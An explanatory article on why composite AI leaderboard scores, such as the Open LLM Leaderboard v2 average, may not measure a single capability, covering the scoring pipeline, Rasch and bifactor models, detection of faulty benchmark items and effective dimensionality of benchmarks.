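# Why aggregated AI leaderboard scores can be structurally uninterpretable: unidimensionality, commensurability and local independence

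## How item answers become one leaderboard score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark results. The best-known leaderboards for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, combine each model's results on several benchmarks into a single number, the composite. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of one such leaderboard, notes that funders refer to these rankings and that researchers use them to compare training methods and to estimate how capability grows with model size.

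All of these uses treat the composite score as an amount of capability. Some well-known reasons to doubt this are that a model may have seen the questions during training or that the answer key may contain mistakes. But even if every question were sound and every developer honest, answers to different questions would add up to an amount of ability only if they were related to one another in particular ways, which researchers can check. Researchers in psychometrics, the discipline that designs and evaluates tests of human abilities, have worked on such checks since the early twentieth century, but their use on AI leaderboards is recent.

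### From answers to a composite

The Open LLM Leaderboard is a convenient example because its item-level answers are public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, opened it in 2023 to run every model on the same questions in the same set-up. A second version, v2, replaced the old benchmarks with six harder ones in June 2024. The launch post for v2, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, gives two reasons for the change: models had reached baseline human performance on several of the old benchmarks, and some showed signs of having trained on the test material.

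| Benchmark | Content | Items | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects, with ten options | 11,864 | 34% |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 varied tasks, among them arithmetic, logic and sarcasm detection | 5,758 | 49% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions by experts in each field | 1,192 | 30% |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries, object placement and team allocation, in texts of about 1,000 words | 712 | 43% |
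| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 686 | 12% |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions, such as including a given keyword | 531 | 42% |

An item here is one scored question or task. The counts come from Hardy and colleagues, who dropped missing values. Other researchers have cleaned the same data differently. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), for instance, keeps 1,324 items from MATH but only 198 from GPQA, because it uses one of that benchmark's three subsets.

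First, software gives each item to the model, extracts an answer from its response, and records 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that "I don't know" generally earns nothing on these benchmarks, so it is recorded the same way as a confident error. The extraction can also go wrong. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its software had rejected correct MATH answers because of their formatting, and it marked 3,751 models again. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average MATH score rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although neither the models nor the questions had changed.

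The marks fill a response matrix, with one row for each model and one column for each item. Hardy and colleagues analysed a matrix of 4,287 models and about 20,700 items, with 87.9 million recorded answers. Every later step in computing the leaderboard score discards some of this information.

The next step replaces a model's marks on each benchmark with the share of items it answered correctly, which reduces about 20,700 marks to six scores. Two models that each answer 300 of IFEval's 531 items correctly get the same score, even if they have only 69 correct items in common, the smallest overlap possible.

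Hugging Face then rescales the scores, because guessing earns more on some benchmarks than on others. A random choice between two options is right half the time, and a random choice among ten is right a tenth of the time. The rescaling puts the chance level at 0 and a perfect result at 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (share correct − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

When v2 opened, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a rescaled score of 4.92 on GPQA, whose questions have four options. That score corresponds to about 29% correct answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

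Some benchmarks have parts with different numbers of options, so each part is rescaled separately. The leaderboard team explained the procedure for MuSR in *Raw results to normalized results*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face's site, after Ilyasch2 asked how to reproduce the published scores. Murder mysteries have two options, object placements have five and team allocations have three, so the chance levels are 50%, 20% and 33.3%. Suppose a model solves 60% of the mysteries, 30% of the placements and 30% of the allocations. The rescaled results are 20, 12.5 and 0, because the rule sets anything below chance to 0. The model's MuSR score is their mean, 10.8, compared with 40 without rescaling.

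Finally, the leaderboard averages the six rescaled scores with equal weight. At launch, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led with a composite of 43.02, followed by Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Because the benchmarks have equal weight but different numbers of items, individual items have very unequal weights. IFEval and MMLU-Pro each make up a sixth of the composite, but MMLU-Pro has 22 times as many items. Even after rescaling, one more correct answer on IFEval raises the composite about 20 times as much as one more on MMLU-Pro. Hugging Face says that rescaling effectively changes the benchmarks' weights.

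*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that v2 of the leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, when it held 4,576 models, and that its creators gave obsolescence as the reason. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as archived, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023. The newest models in the data are therefore well over a year old, so applying conclusions from them to current models requires some caution.

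### Composites in use in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes one of the main current composites, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. The evaluations differ from one another more than the six benchmarks of v2 did. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that call for reasoning or knowledge, and the hard subset of CritPt, which has only 40 science problems, each carry 10% of the total weight.

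AA-Briefcase, which has 15% of the weight, consists of 91 office tasks from simulated business projects. AI judges compare pairs of submissions and check each submission against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis combines the verdicts into an Elo rating, the kind chess players earn from wins and losses, rather than a share of correct answers. To include this rating in an average of percentages, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a rating of 1,000, so its score is 0.25.

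The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory (IRT) instead of a fixed average. IRT is a family of statistical models that give the probability of a correct answer as a function of ability and of properties of the item, such as its difficulty. The index treats each whole benchmark as an item. It puts results from 37 benchmarks on a common scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and it can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, publishes a confidence interval with each score. The intervals for Qwen3.7-Max (153.2, from 150.8 to 160.4) and GLM-5.2 (152.7, from 149.0 to 159.7) overlap so much that the order of the two models is uncertain.

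Outsiders usually need the item-level answers to check what such a composite measures. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that leaderboards publish aggregated results but do not consistently release item-level data. They compare this to reporting an exam average without the evidence needed to judge the exam. HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, is one exception, and their own analyses use its item-level data. They have also started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect more.

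It is unclear how much of the item-level data behind the two current indexes outsiders can obtain. The Epoch index is calculated from benchmark scores, so it does not require individual answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming, and its current index includes a private set of 657 workflow tasks. Keeping questions private makes it harder to tune a model to them, but it also prevents independent researchers from examining them.

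### Latent ability, factors and loadings

The response matrix contains right and wrong answers. Researchers can't observe capability directly, so they assume an unobserved quantity, called a latent ability, to explain those answers. An invented table with four models and four items is enough to show how this inference works.

| Model | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Format 1 | Format 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
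| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the items are arithmetic problems, and the other two are instructions for formatting an answer. Every model that solves one sum solves the other, so the correlation between those columns is 1. The two formatting items also have a correlation of 1. The correlation between a sum and a formatting item is 0. For example, of the two models that solve Sum 1, one passes Format 1 and one fails it, and the two models that miss Sum 1 split the same way.

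A researcher would explain this pattern with two factors. A factor is a latent variable inferred from correlations, and a loading is how strongly an item depends on a factor. Here the sums have a loading of 1 on the first factor and 0 on the second, while the formatting items have a loading of 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The calculation shows only that certain columns vary together. Calling the factors "arithmetic" and "formatting" is an interpretation that the researcher has to defend separately.

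Real data are less tidy. A model may solve one sum and miss the next, most loadings lie somewhere between the extremes, and an item can load on several factors. The usual treatment, which Hardy and colleagues follow, supposes that a continuous strength of response lies behind each answer:

strength of response = item constant + loading × ability + item noise

The answer is correct when this strength exceeds a threshold for the item. If there are several abilities, the equation has one "loading × ability" term for each. The noise term covers whatever is specific to one model's answer to one item.

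### The assumptions and the argument

Hardy and colleagues identify three assumptions that justify compressing the response matrix into a composite score. Unidimensionality means that one latent ability accounts for all systematic differences between models on a set of items, here those of one benchmark. Commensurability means that a point on one benchmark represents the same amount of the measured quantity as a point on another. Local independence means that, among models with the same latent ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another.

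The invented table violates two of these assumptions if we treat it as a single benchmark. It is not unidimensional, because its items depend on two abilities. If we still assign Q and R the same single ability because their totals are equal, local independence also fails, since a correct answer to Sum 1 reveals the result on Sum 2.

The case against reading a composite as an amount of capability can now take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

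1. People read a leaderboard ranking as a claim about capability.
2. That reading requires unidimensionality, commensurability and local independence, at least approximately.
3. On leaderboards that researchers have tested, these assumptions fail.
4. The composite therefore mixes capability with other things, in proportions that the number itself does not reveal.

There is little to dispute in the first premise. Artificial Analysis, for example, calls its index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence".

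Defenders of composite scores have more room to dispute the second premise. Someone who only wants to summarize success on these particular tasks, with weights chosen for a purpose, makes no claim about a latent ability and does not need all three assumptions. But it is ordinary to ask for evidence from anyone who does make that claim. Jiang and colleagues cite the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the consensus guidelines for tests of people, under which developers should provide evidence about a test's internal structure whenever they interpret a single aggregate score as a meaningful summary.

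The third premise is empirical, and much of its support comes from v2. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures on those data. A structure with a general ability plus a further one for each benchmark fit better than either a single ability for everything or a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark. Even after accounting for the general and benchmark-specific abilities, some pairs of items remained correlated. The data cover one leaderboard at one date, and the researchers acknowledge that its open models do not represent all language models. The same assumptions probably fail for the indexes of late 2026, because these combine even more varied tasks, but that is an extrapolation.

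Hardy and colleagues write that aggregation makes scores "structurally uninterpretable" when the assumptions fail. The composite also reflects skills that matter on only one benchmark, redundant items that count the same success twice, and ecosystem noise, which is variation tied to submitters, tuning, test conditions or the choice of benchmarks. A reader therefore cannot tell from a score difference alone, such as the six points between Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, what the higher-placed model has more of. This does not imply that composites are random or that the models at the top and bottom of the table are interchangeable.

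This problem is distinct from sampling error, the uncertainty that arises because a benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. For a benchmark with *n* items and a share correct of *p*, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At the average scores on v2, this is 2.1 percentage points for IFEval and 0.4 for MMLU-Pro, and four times as many items would halve both figures. Kearns describes a similar hope that, with many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning, the law of large numbers will improve the estimate even if each benchmark has faults. This works if the faults are unrelated and the benchmarks share one underlying ability. It does not help with models Q and R, which both score 50%. If each were given 1,000 sums and 1,000 formatting instructions and performed as before, both would score 50% again, with a far smaller standard error. The more precise score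 would still not show that Q cannot follow a format and R cannot add.

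## When a total score captures everything the answers say about ability

Models Q and R had the same total but solved different items. Their totals would still contain all the information the answers give about each model's latent ability if knowing which items a model solved added nothing to knowing how many it solved. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic for the ability.

Coin tosses are the simplest case. If ten tosses give seven heads, the order of heads and tails adds no information about the coin's bias, because for any given bias, all orders with seven heads are equally likely. Test items are more complicated because they differ in difficulty. If a model solves the hard items and misses the easy ones, its answers might seem to contain information about its ability that the total leaves out.

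In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) work out when that expectation is wrong. They treat summarizing a model by its share of correct answers as an assumption that the total is sufficient, and they show that only one kind of item is compatible with that assumption.

### From sufficiency to the Rasch model

The derivation starts from local independence. At a fixed ability, the probability of a whole pattern of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Now compare two patterns that differ by one swap. In pattern *x*, a model solves item *j* and misses item *k*. In pattern *y*, it misses *j* and solves *k*. All the other answers are the same, so the totals are equal. When we divide the probability of *x* by the probability of *y*, the other items cancel:

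P(*x*) / P(*y*) = (odds on item *j*) / (odds on item *k*)

The odds on an item are the probability of solving it divided by the probability of missing it.

If the total is sufficient, this ratio must be the same at every level of ability. If it were larger for strong models than for weak ones, observing *x* instead of *y* would be evidence of a strong model, and the total would not contain that evidence. The odds on item *j* must therefore be a fixed multiple of the odds on item *k*, so their logarithms differ by a constant. This holds for every pair of items, so we can choose one item as a reference and write the log-odds on any other item as the reference item's log-odds plus a constant.

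Ability has no natural unit, so we are free to define it as the log-odds on the reference item. If we reverse the sign of each item's constant and call it the item's difficulty, the result is

log-odds of success = ability − item difficulty

This is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves the item half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is two units above, 88%.

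Conversely, if the items follow the Rasch model, the total is sufficient. Suppose an easy item has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 2. At any ability, a model's odds of solving the easy item are e², or about 7.4, times its odds of solving the hard one. Among models that solve exactly one of the two, about 88% will therefore have solved the easy item, whether their ability is 0, 2 or 3. The 12% that solved only the hard item are no stronger on average than the rest, so they should get no extra credit.

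Under the Rasch model, everyone with the same total gets the same ability estimate. Other models may not have this property. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) compares two models that classify test takers as proficient or not. The more restricted model shares the property with the Rasch model, and it gave everyone with the same total the same classification. Under the more flexible model, some people with a total of two were classified as proficient and others were not, and the same was true for totals of three, four and five.

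Truong and colleagues also offer a lemma that a sufficient total implies a single latent ability. The conclusion is correct, but the formula in their proof omits the item constants, which would give every item the same difficulty. Their main theorem restores the constants, and the correct form is

log-odds of success on item *j* = *f* + constant for item *j*

Here *f* may combine several abilities, but it is the same for all items, so the abilities affect the answers only through the single number *f*. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) describes an older derivation by Fischer that assumes a single ability from the start.

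### Items that differ in discrimination

Sijtsma and colleagues acknowledge that the Rasch model rarely fits real answers adequately. One reason is that it makes every item respond equally sharply to ability. The two-parameter model drops this restriction and gives each item a discrimination, which plays the same part as a loading:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − item difficulty)

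On an item with low discrimination, a weak model is nearly as likely to answer correctly as a strong one. When two items differ in discrimination, the ratio between the probability of getting only the first right and the probability of getting only the second right changes with ability, so the plain total is no longer sufficient. Stout (1989) points out in *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach with Applications to Unidimensionality Assessment* that a weighted total takes its place. In this total, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination.

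The following invented example has four items, all with difficulty 0.

| Item | Discrimination | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 4 | 2 |
| Ability estimate | | 0.42 | −0.42 |

The estimate is the ability at which the expected weighted total equals the observed one. At an ability of 0.42, a model has a 70% chance on each of the first two items and a 60% chance on each of the others. Its expected weighted total is 2 × 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 4, which is model A's observed weighted total. On a new item with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, we would expect A to succeed 60% of the time and B 40%, although their unweighted totals are equal. Four items are far too few to be confident of this difference (each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7), but a long test could reliably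 distinguish models with equal unweighted totals in the same way.

The v2 composite gives an IFEval item about 20 times the weight of an MMLU-Pro item, mainly because IFEval has fewer items, not because its items discriminate more sharply. By the same algebra, even if a single ability lay behind all six benchmarks, the composite would keep all the information about it only if an IFEval item also discriminated about 20 times as sharply as an MMLU-Pro item.

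Weighting by discrimination does not always help, because researchers have to estimate the discriminations from limited data. Sijtsma and colleagues simulated answers from the two-parameter model, so they knew each test taker's true ability. They checked whether the plain total or the estimated ability correlated more closely with true ability. In many conditions, the plain total did better in most of the simulated data sets, and where it did worse, the gap was small.

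### Two abilities behind one total

With a second ability, the total can hide much larger differences. Suppose half of a benchmark's items depend only on arithmetic and half only on formatting. Model C has a 90% chance of getting each arithmetic item right and a 30% chance on each formatting item, while model D's chances are the reverse. Both have an expected score of 60%. If all the items have difficulty 0, C has an arithmetic ability of 2.2 and a formatting ability of −0.8, and D has the reverse. Someone who needs arithmetic done would get three times as many correct answers from C as from D.

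Hardy and colleagues prove the general result in Proposition A.1 that when items depend on more than one ability, models with different abilities can have identical totals. Their proof exchanges strengths between abilities in the same way. Read literally, the proposition is rather weak, because two models of unequal ability can also tie by luck on a perfectly unidimensional test. On a Rasch test, however, enough additional items would separate those two models, because luck averages out and the expected total rises with ability. Additional items would not separate C from D, or Q from R.

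Reporting arithmetic and formatting separately would distinguish C from D. Leaderboards already do something similar when they publish each benchmark's score next to the composite. Proposition 4.1 is a stronger claim because it concerns the full set of benchmark scores.

### Six scores and seven abilities

The stronger claim depends on the structure that Hardy and colleagues prefer for the v2 data, with a general ability and a further one for each benchmark. Psychometricians call it the bifactor model:

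log-odds of success = general loading × general ability + specific loading × specific ability − item difficulty

*K* benchmarks give *K* scores but involve *K* + 1 abilities, one general and one specific to each benchmark. For v2, there are six scores and seven unknowns. Higher specific abilities can offset a lower general ability, so many combinations of abilities fit the same six scores.

Suppose every loading is 1 and every difficulty is 0. Model E has a general ability of 1 and specific abilities of 0, while Model F has a general ability of 0 and specific abilities of 1. Both have log-odds of 1 of answering any item correctly, so their expected score is 73% on all six benchmarks. On a seventh benchmark, for which both have a specific ability of 0, E's expected score is still 73%, but F's is only 50%.

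E and F have the same chance of success on every item, so even the full response matrix could not distinguish them. The six scores therefore lose no information here, so the counting argument doesn't quite show the failure of sufficiency that Hardy and colleagues take it to show. Six plain scores do lose information when loadings vary between items within a benchmark, as they usually do. Sufficiency then requires seven weighted totals: one across all items, weighted by the general loadings, and one for each benchmark, weighted by the specific loadings.

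We can also learn a lot about a quantity without determining it. Suppose all seven abilities are independent and normally distributed among models, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among models with an expected score of 73% on all six benchmarks, the general ability averages about 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. F's value of 0 is possible but unusual, because it requires six independent specific abilities to all be high. Longer benchmarks would not reduce this uncertainty, but more benchmarks would. With 24 benchmarks, the standard deviation would be 0.2.

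### Order without sufficiency

A score can lose information and still be meaningful. A thermometer that shows only whole degrees still shows which of two days was warmer if the difference is large enough. Likewise, a leaderboard total can still be meaningful if models with higher totals tend to have more ability.

When a test measures a single ability, grouping test takers by total score puts the groups in the right order of ability under much milder conditions than those of the Rasch model. Sijtsma and colleagues draw attention to Grayson's 1988 proof of this, which psychometricians largely ignored. The proof assumes right-or-wrong items, one latent ability, local independence, and a probability of success that never falls as ability rises. Under these assumptions, the share of test takers above any given level of ability is at least as large in a group with a higher total as in a group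 with a lower one. The two-parameter model meets these conditions. Models A and B show that the total can still miss differences between test takers in the same group.

Ligtvoet (2025), in *Inferences of associated latent variables by the observable test scores*, extends a weaker version of this result to several abilities. He assumes that higher ability never reduces the chance of success and that the abilities are "associated", meaning roughly that they do not trade off against one another. Low totals and low values of any one ability then occur together at least as often as they would by chance. This covers the bifactor model if all its loadings are zero or positive, so a composite can be a rough guide to general ability even though it is not a sufficient statistic. The result rules out a negative relationship between the total and each ability, but the relationship may be weak, and Ligtvoet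 notes that the total reveals nothing else about the structure of the abilities.

Hardy and colleagues compared the published v2 ranking with a ranking by estimated general ability, after adjusting for differences linked to submitters and tuning. The rank correlation was 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% remained in the top 1%. The composite therefore seems adequate for sorting models into broad groups but poor at identifying the best ones.

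Stout's condition for a useful total lies between strict unidimensionality and Ligtvoet's minimal requirement. He argues that strict unidimensionality is unrealistic because nearly every item draws on some minor skill of its own. He therefore replaces local independence with essential independence, which requires that, with the ability of interest held fixed, the average covariance between pairs of items approaches zero as the test gets longer. Some pairs may remain related. A test is essentially unidimensional if one ability is enough to meet this requirement and the average chance of success does not fall as that ability rises.

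One of Stout's examples is a reading test with five questions on each paragraph. Knowledge of a paragraph's topic helps with its five questions, so under the strict definition a test with 100 paragraphs involves 101 abilities: reading and knowledge of each topic. But each question shares a topic with only 4 of the other 499, so the average covariance is tiny and the test is essentially unidimensional, with reading as its one dominant ability. Stout proves that, as such a test grows, the share of correct answers comes to depend only on the dominant ability, and so ranks test takers correctly. The same is true of every sizeable subset of the questions.

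The requirement about subsets matters because a total score can become more precise while measuring a mixture of abilities. Stout considers a test in which the even-numbered items depend on one ability and the odd-numbered items on another. As the test grows, its total score measures the average of the two abilities more and more precisely, but the two halves rank people differently. He makes a similar point about a mathematics test that contains some purely verbal items. If these occur only at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there are just 10 among the first 1,024 items and their influence fades as the test grows, but if every tenth item is verbal, their influence persists.

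A composite of six benchmarks is more like the test with two halves than the reading test, because each benchmark keeps a sixth of the weight however long it is. If the benchmarks draw on substantially different abilities, the composite measures a mixture of them. A single benchmark is more likely to be essentially unidimensional. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found that the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, was consistent with one factor. This is weak evidence, however, because it comes from only 29 models.

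### Finding faulty items

Truong and colleagues use this theory to find suspicious benchmark items. If success on a benchmark depends on one ability, and more of that ability makes success on each item more likely, then models that solve one item should be at least as likely to solve any other item as models that fail the first. No two items should therefore correlate negatively, apart from sampling error, and an item that correlates negatively with many others is suspicious. This prediction doesn't require the full Rasch model, since Grayson's milder conditions are enough.

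They applied the idea to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models per benchmark on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each item, they calculated the average tetrachoric correlation with all the others, which estimates the correlation between the continuous variables assumed to underlie the right and wrong answers. Experts, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then examined the 50 most suspicious items on each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty.

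Some of the faults directly explain why good models did badly. One item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood it and wrote about birds scored better. In ThaiExam, software that converted scanned pages into text had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so the correct option was missing. On one question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the marking software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such faults can matter a lot when most models score highly. Truong and colleagues report that an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest.

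The method misses some invalid items. Earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K items as invalid, and none of the statistics that Truong and colleagues tested on this set detected all 88. The method works better with more models and more varied ones. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

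A second ability can also produce a negative correlation, even if nothing is wrong with the item. Suppose that, among the models tested, those tuned to follow formatting instructions tend to be worse at arithmetic. In a benchmark of 95 sums and 5 formatting items, the formatting items would correlate negatively with most of the others, and the method would flag all five. Truong and colleagues show that two items can correlate negatively if they depend on different abilities in sufficiently different ways, but that the correlation stays positive if the abilities are positively correlated and no item becomes harder as an ability rises.

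The statistic alone therefore cannot show whether the item or the assumption of a single ability is at fault. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) developed a related method, but they recommend it only as a first filter for human reviewers and do not try to diagnose why an item fits badly. They count items that call on skills outside the intended ability as bad, just like items with a wrong answer key. That is reasonable if the benchmark's designers have defined the ability narrowly. Otherwise, deleting the five formatting items would make the benchmark look more unidimensional only because it no longer tested formatting.

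## Unidimensionality within a benchmark

A set of items is unidimensional for a population of models if we can give each model a single number, its ability, such that local independence holds among models with the same ability and the probability of success on every item never falls as ability rises.

Without the second condition, any table of results would satisfy the definition. If we number the four models in the invented table S = 1, Q = 2, R = 3 and P = 4, the number determines every answer, so no correlation between items remains once the number is fixed, and the first condition holds trivially. But R misses the sums that Q solves, despite having a higher number, which violates the second condition. Swapping Q and R fixes the order for the sums but breaks it for the formatting items. If we give Q and R the same number, the first condition fails. The table therefore needs two abilities.

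The definition refers to a population because the same items can be unidimensional for some models and not for others. If nobody had submitted R, we could order the remaining models S, Q, P, and one ability would explain all their answers.

In the psychometrics course text *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs calls unidimensionality a strong and sometimes indefensible claim. If it is false, the estimated item properties and scores can be distorted, and conclusions about growth are especially vulnerable. On a leaderboard, growth means the improvement from one generation of models to the next. If the benchmark measures several abilities, a higher score might come from improvement in only one of them.

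### Four properties that resemble unidimensionality

Test developers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For a test with *k* items,

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

Alpha approaches 1 when items vary together, because the total then varies much more than it would if they were unrelated. Suppose we extend the invented table to 20 sums and 20 formatting items, with the same pattern of answers. Half the models pass each item, so each item has a variance of 0.25 and the variances add up to 10. The totals are 40, 20, 20 and 0, which have a variance of 200. Alpha is 40/39 × (1 − 10/200) = 0.97, which is excellent by the usual standards, even though arithmetic and formatting are unrelated in these four models.

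A benchmark can have a high Cronbach's alpha without measuring a single ability, because alpha rises with the number of items as long as their average correlation is positive, and benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items. A short test can have a low alpha even when its items all depend on a single ability. For example, five items with equal variances that correlate only 0.1 with one another have an alpha of 0.36.

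Positive correlations among all the items are also weak evidence of unidimensionality, because two positively correlated abilities can produce them. Unidimensionality does imply positive correlations, which is why negative ones helped Truong and colleagues find faulty items.

Researchers also look at principal components. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their variance as possible, and each later component does the same with the variance that remains. If a benchmark has 50 arithmetic items and 50 formatting items, with correlations of 0.4 between items of the same kind and 0.2 between items of different kinds, the first component accounts for 31% of the variance. If a benchmark instead has 100 noisier items that all depend on one ability and correlate 0.1 with one another, the first component accounts for only 11%. The first component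 is larger in the benchmark with two abilities because its items are less noisy. The second component is more informative, since it accounts for 11% of the variance in the benchmark with two abilities and less than 1% in the benchmark with one.

The last property is a shared topic label. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including one called "Miscellaneous". *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) leaves this subject out because its questions are too varied to form a coherent domain. But Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a separate one-ability model to each subject and found that the miscellaneous questions had the second-highest average discrimination, at 1.88, and high school mathematics had the lowest, at 0.16.

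A mixed set of questions separated the models along one scale far better than questions with a clear common topic did. This may be because the mathematics questions were too hard for most of these models, and high discrimination doesn't prove that a subject is unidimensional.

### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a quick way to estimate how many different ways of ranking models a benchmark contains. They subtract each item's average from its column of the response matrix, compute the principal components, and combine the components' variances into one figure:

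effective dimensionality = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

In their notation the variances are squared singular values, so the formula is (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴. Physicists call it the participation ratio. The result is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance, and *K* if *K* components have equal shares. The table with P, Q, R and S has two equal components, so its effective dimensionality is 2. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the result is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5.

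When all *k* items have the same variance, we can rewrite the formula in terms of the correlations between them:

effective dimensionality = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean squared correlation)

The main weakness of effective dimensionality is that anything that weakens correlations raises it, whether or not a further ability is involved. The 100 noisy items that depend on one ability have a squared correlation of 0.01, so this version gives them an effective dimensionality of 100 / 1.99, or about 50.

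Marking answers right or wrong weakens the correlations between items. This is partly due to chance, since a model whose ability matches an item's difficulty succeeds only half the time. But it happens even without chance. Suppose one ability determines every answer, and the best 90% of models solve each item in the first half of a benchmark, while only the best 10% solve each item in the second half. The correlation between an easy item and a hard one is then only 0.11, compared with 1 between items in the same half. The effective dimensionality is 1.98, so the difference in difficulty looks almost exactly like a second ability.

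Sha and Zhao measured this bias by simulating right-or-wrong answers from a known number of abilities, between 1 and 20. The estimated effective dimensionality was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when there were few abilities, but it ranked the simulated benchmarks almost correctly (rank correlation 0.98). Using tetrachoric correlations, which account for right-or-wrong marking, roughly halves the estimates. Sha and Zhao therefore treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound and a screening tool.

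The figure also depends on which models researchers test. It cannot exceed the number of models, and models in a larger collection usually differ in more ways. For BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it falls from 29 with 153 models to 7 with 10. For the individual questions in MMLU-Pro, it was 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with 118. The kind of model matters too. When Sha and Zhao added one randomly chosen early agent to a group of later ones on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the figure rose in 86% of trials.

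### What the survey of 22 benchmarks found

Sha and Zhao calculated effective dimensionality for 22 benchmarks. The results ranged from 1.2 to 33, but seven of them come from matrices with only three to seven scores per model, which limits how high those values can be. For four benchmarks with item-level data, they also used parallel analysis, which counts the components that are larger than those in random data.

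| Benchmark | Content | Items | Models | Effective dimensionality | Components by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 1,055 | 52 | 6.2 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 4 |
| BigCodeBench | Practical programming | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 9 |

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) divides its items into 20 categories, but its first component accounts for 81% of the variance. Some categories are near-duplicates. For example, scores in the separate categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript correlate at up to 0.84. Sha and Zhao grouped the categories by their correlations and found seven clusters. BFCL could therefore be said to measure 20, 7, 3 or 1.5 things, and the designers' count of 20 is the hardest to defend.

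MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the effective dimensionality of the subject scores is 1.1. The second version of the formula gives the same result using the average correlation between subjects, which is 0.95: 14 / (1 + 13 × 0.95²) = 1.1. So it hardly matters which subject we use to rank the models in the data.

Agreement between subject scores does not show that the questions measure one ability. If every subject contained the same mixture of recall and calculation, the subject scores would agree almost perfectly, however different those two abilities were. Subject averages can only reveal an ability if some subjects require it more than others.

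BigCodeBench has a single label but a raw effective dimensionality of 29. Sha and Zhao attribute this to the varied logic of its tasks, because 93% of task pairs have absolute correlations below 0.3. Topic seems to matter little, since 100 tasks that use one library, pandas, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries.

But we would also expect weak correlations from noisy items. The average correlation in BigCodeBench is 0.13 in absolute value. If a single ability gave every pair of its 1,140 tasks that correlation, the formula would yield 56, nearly twice the observed figure.

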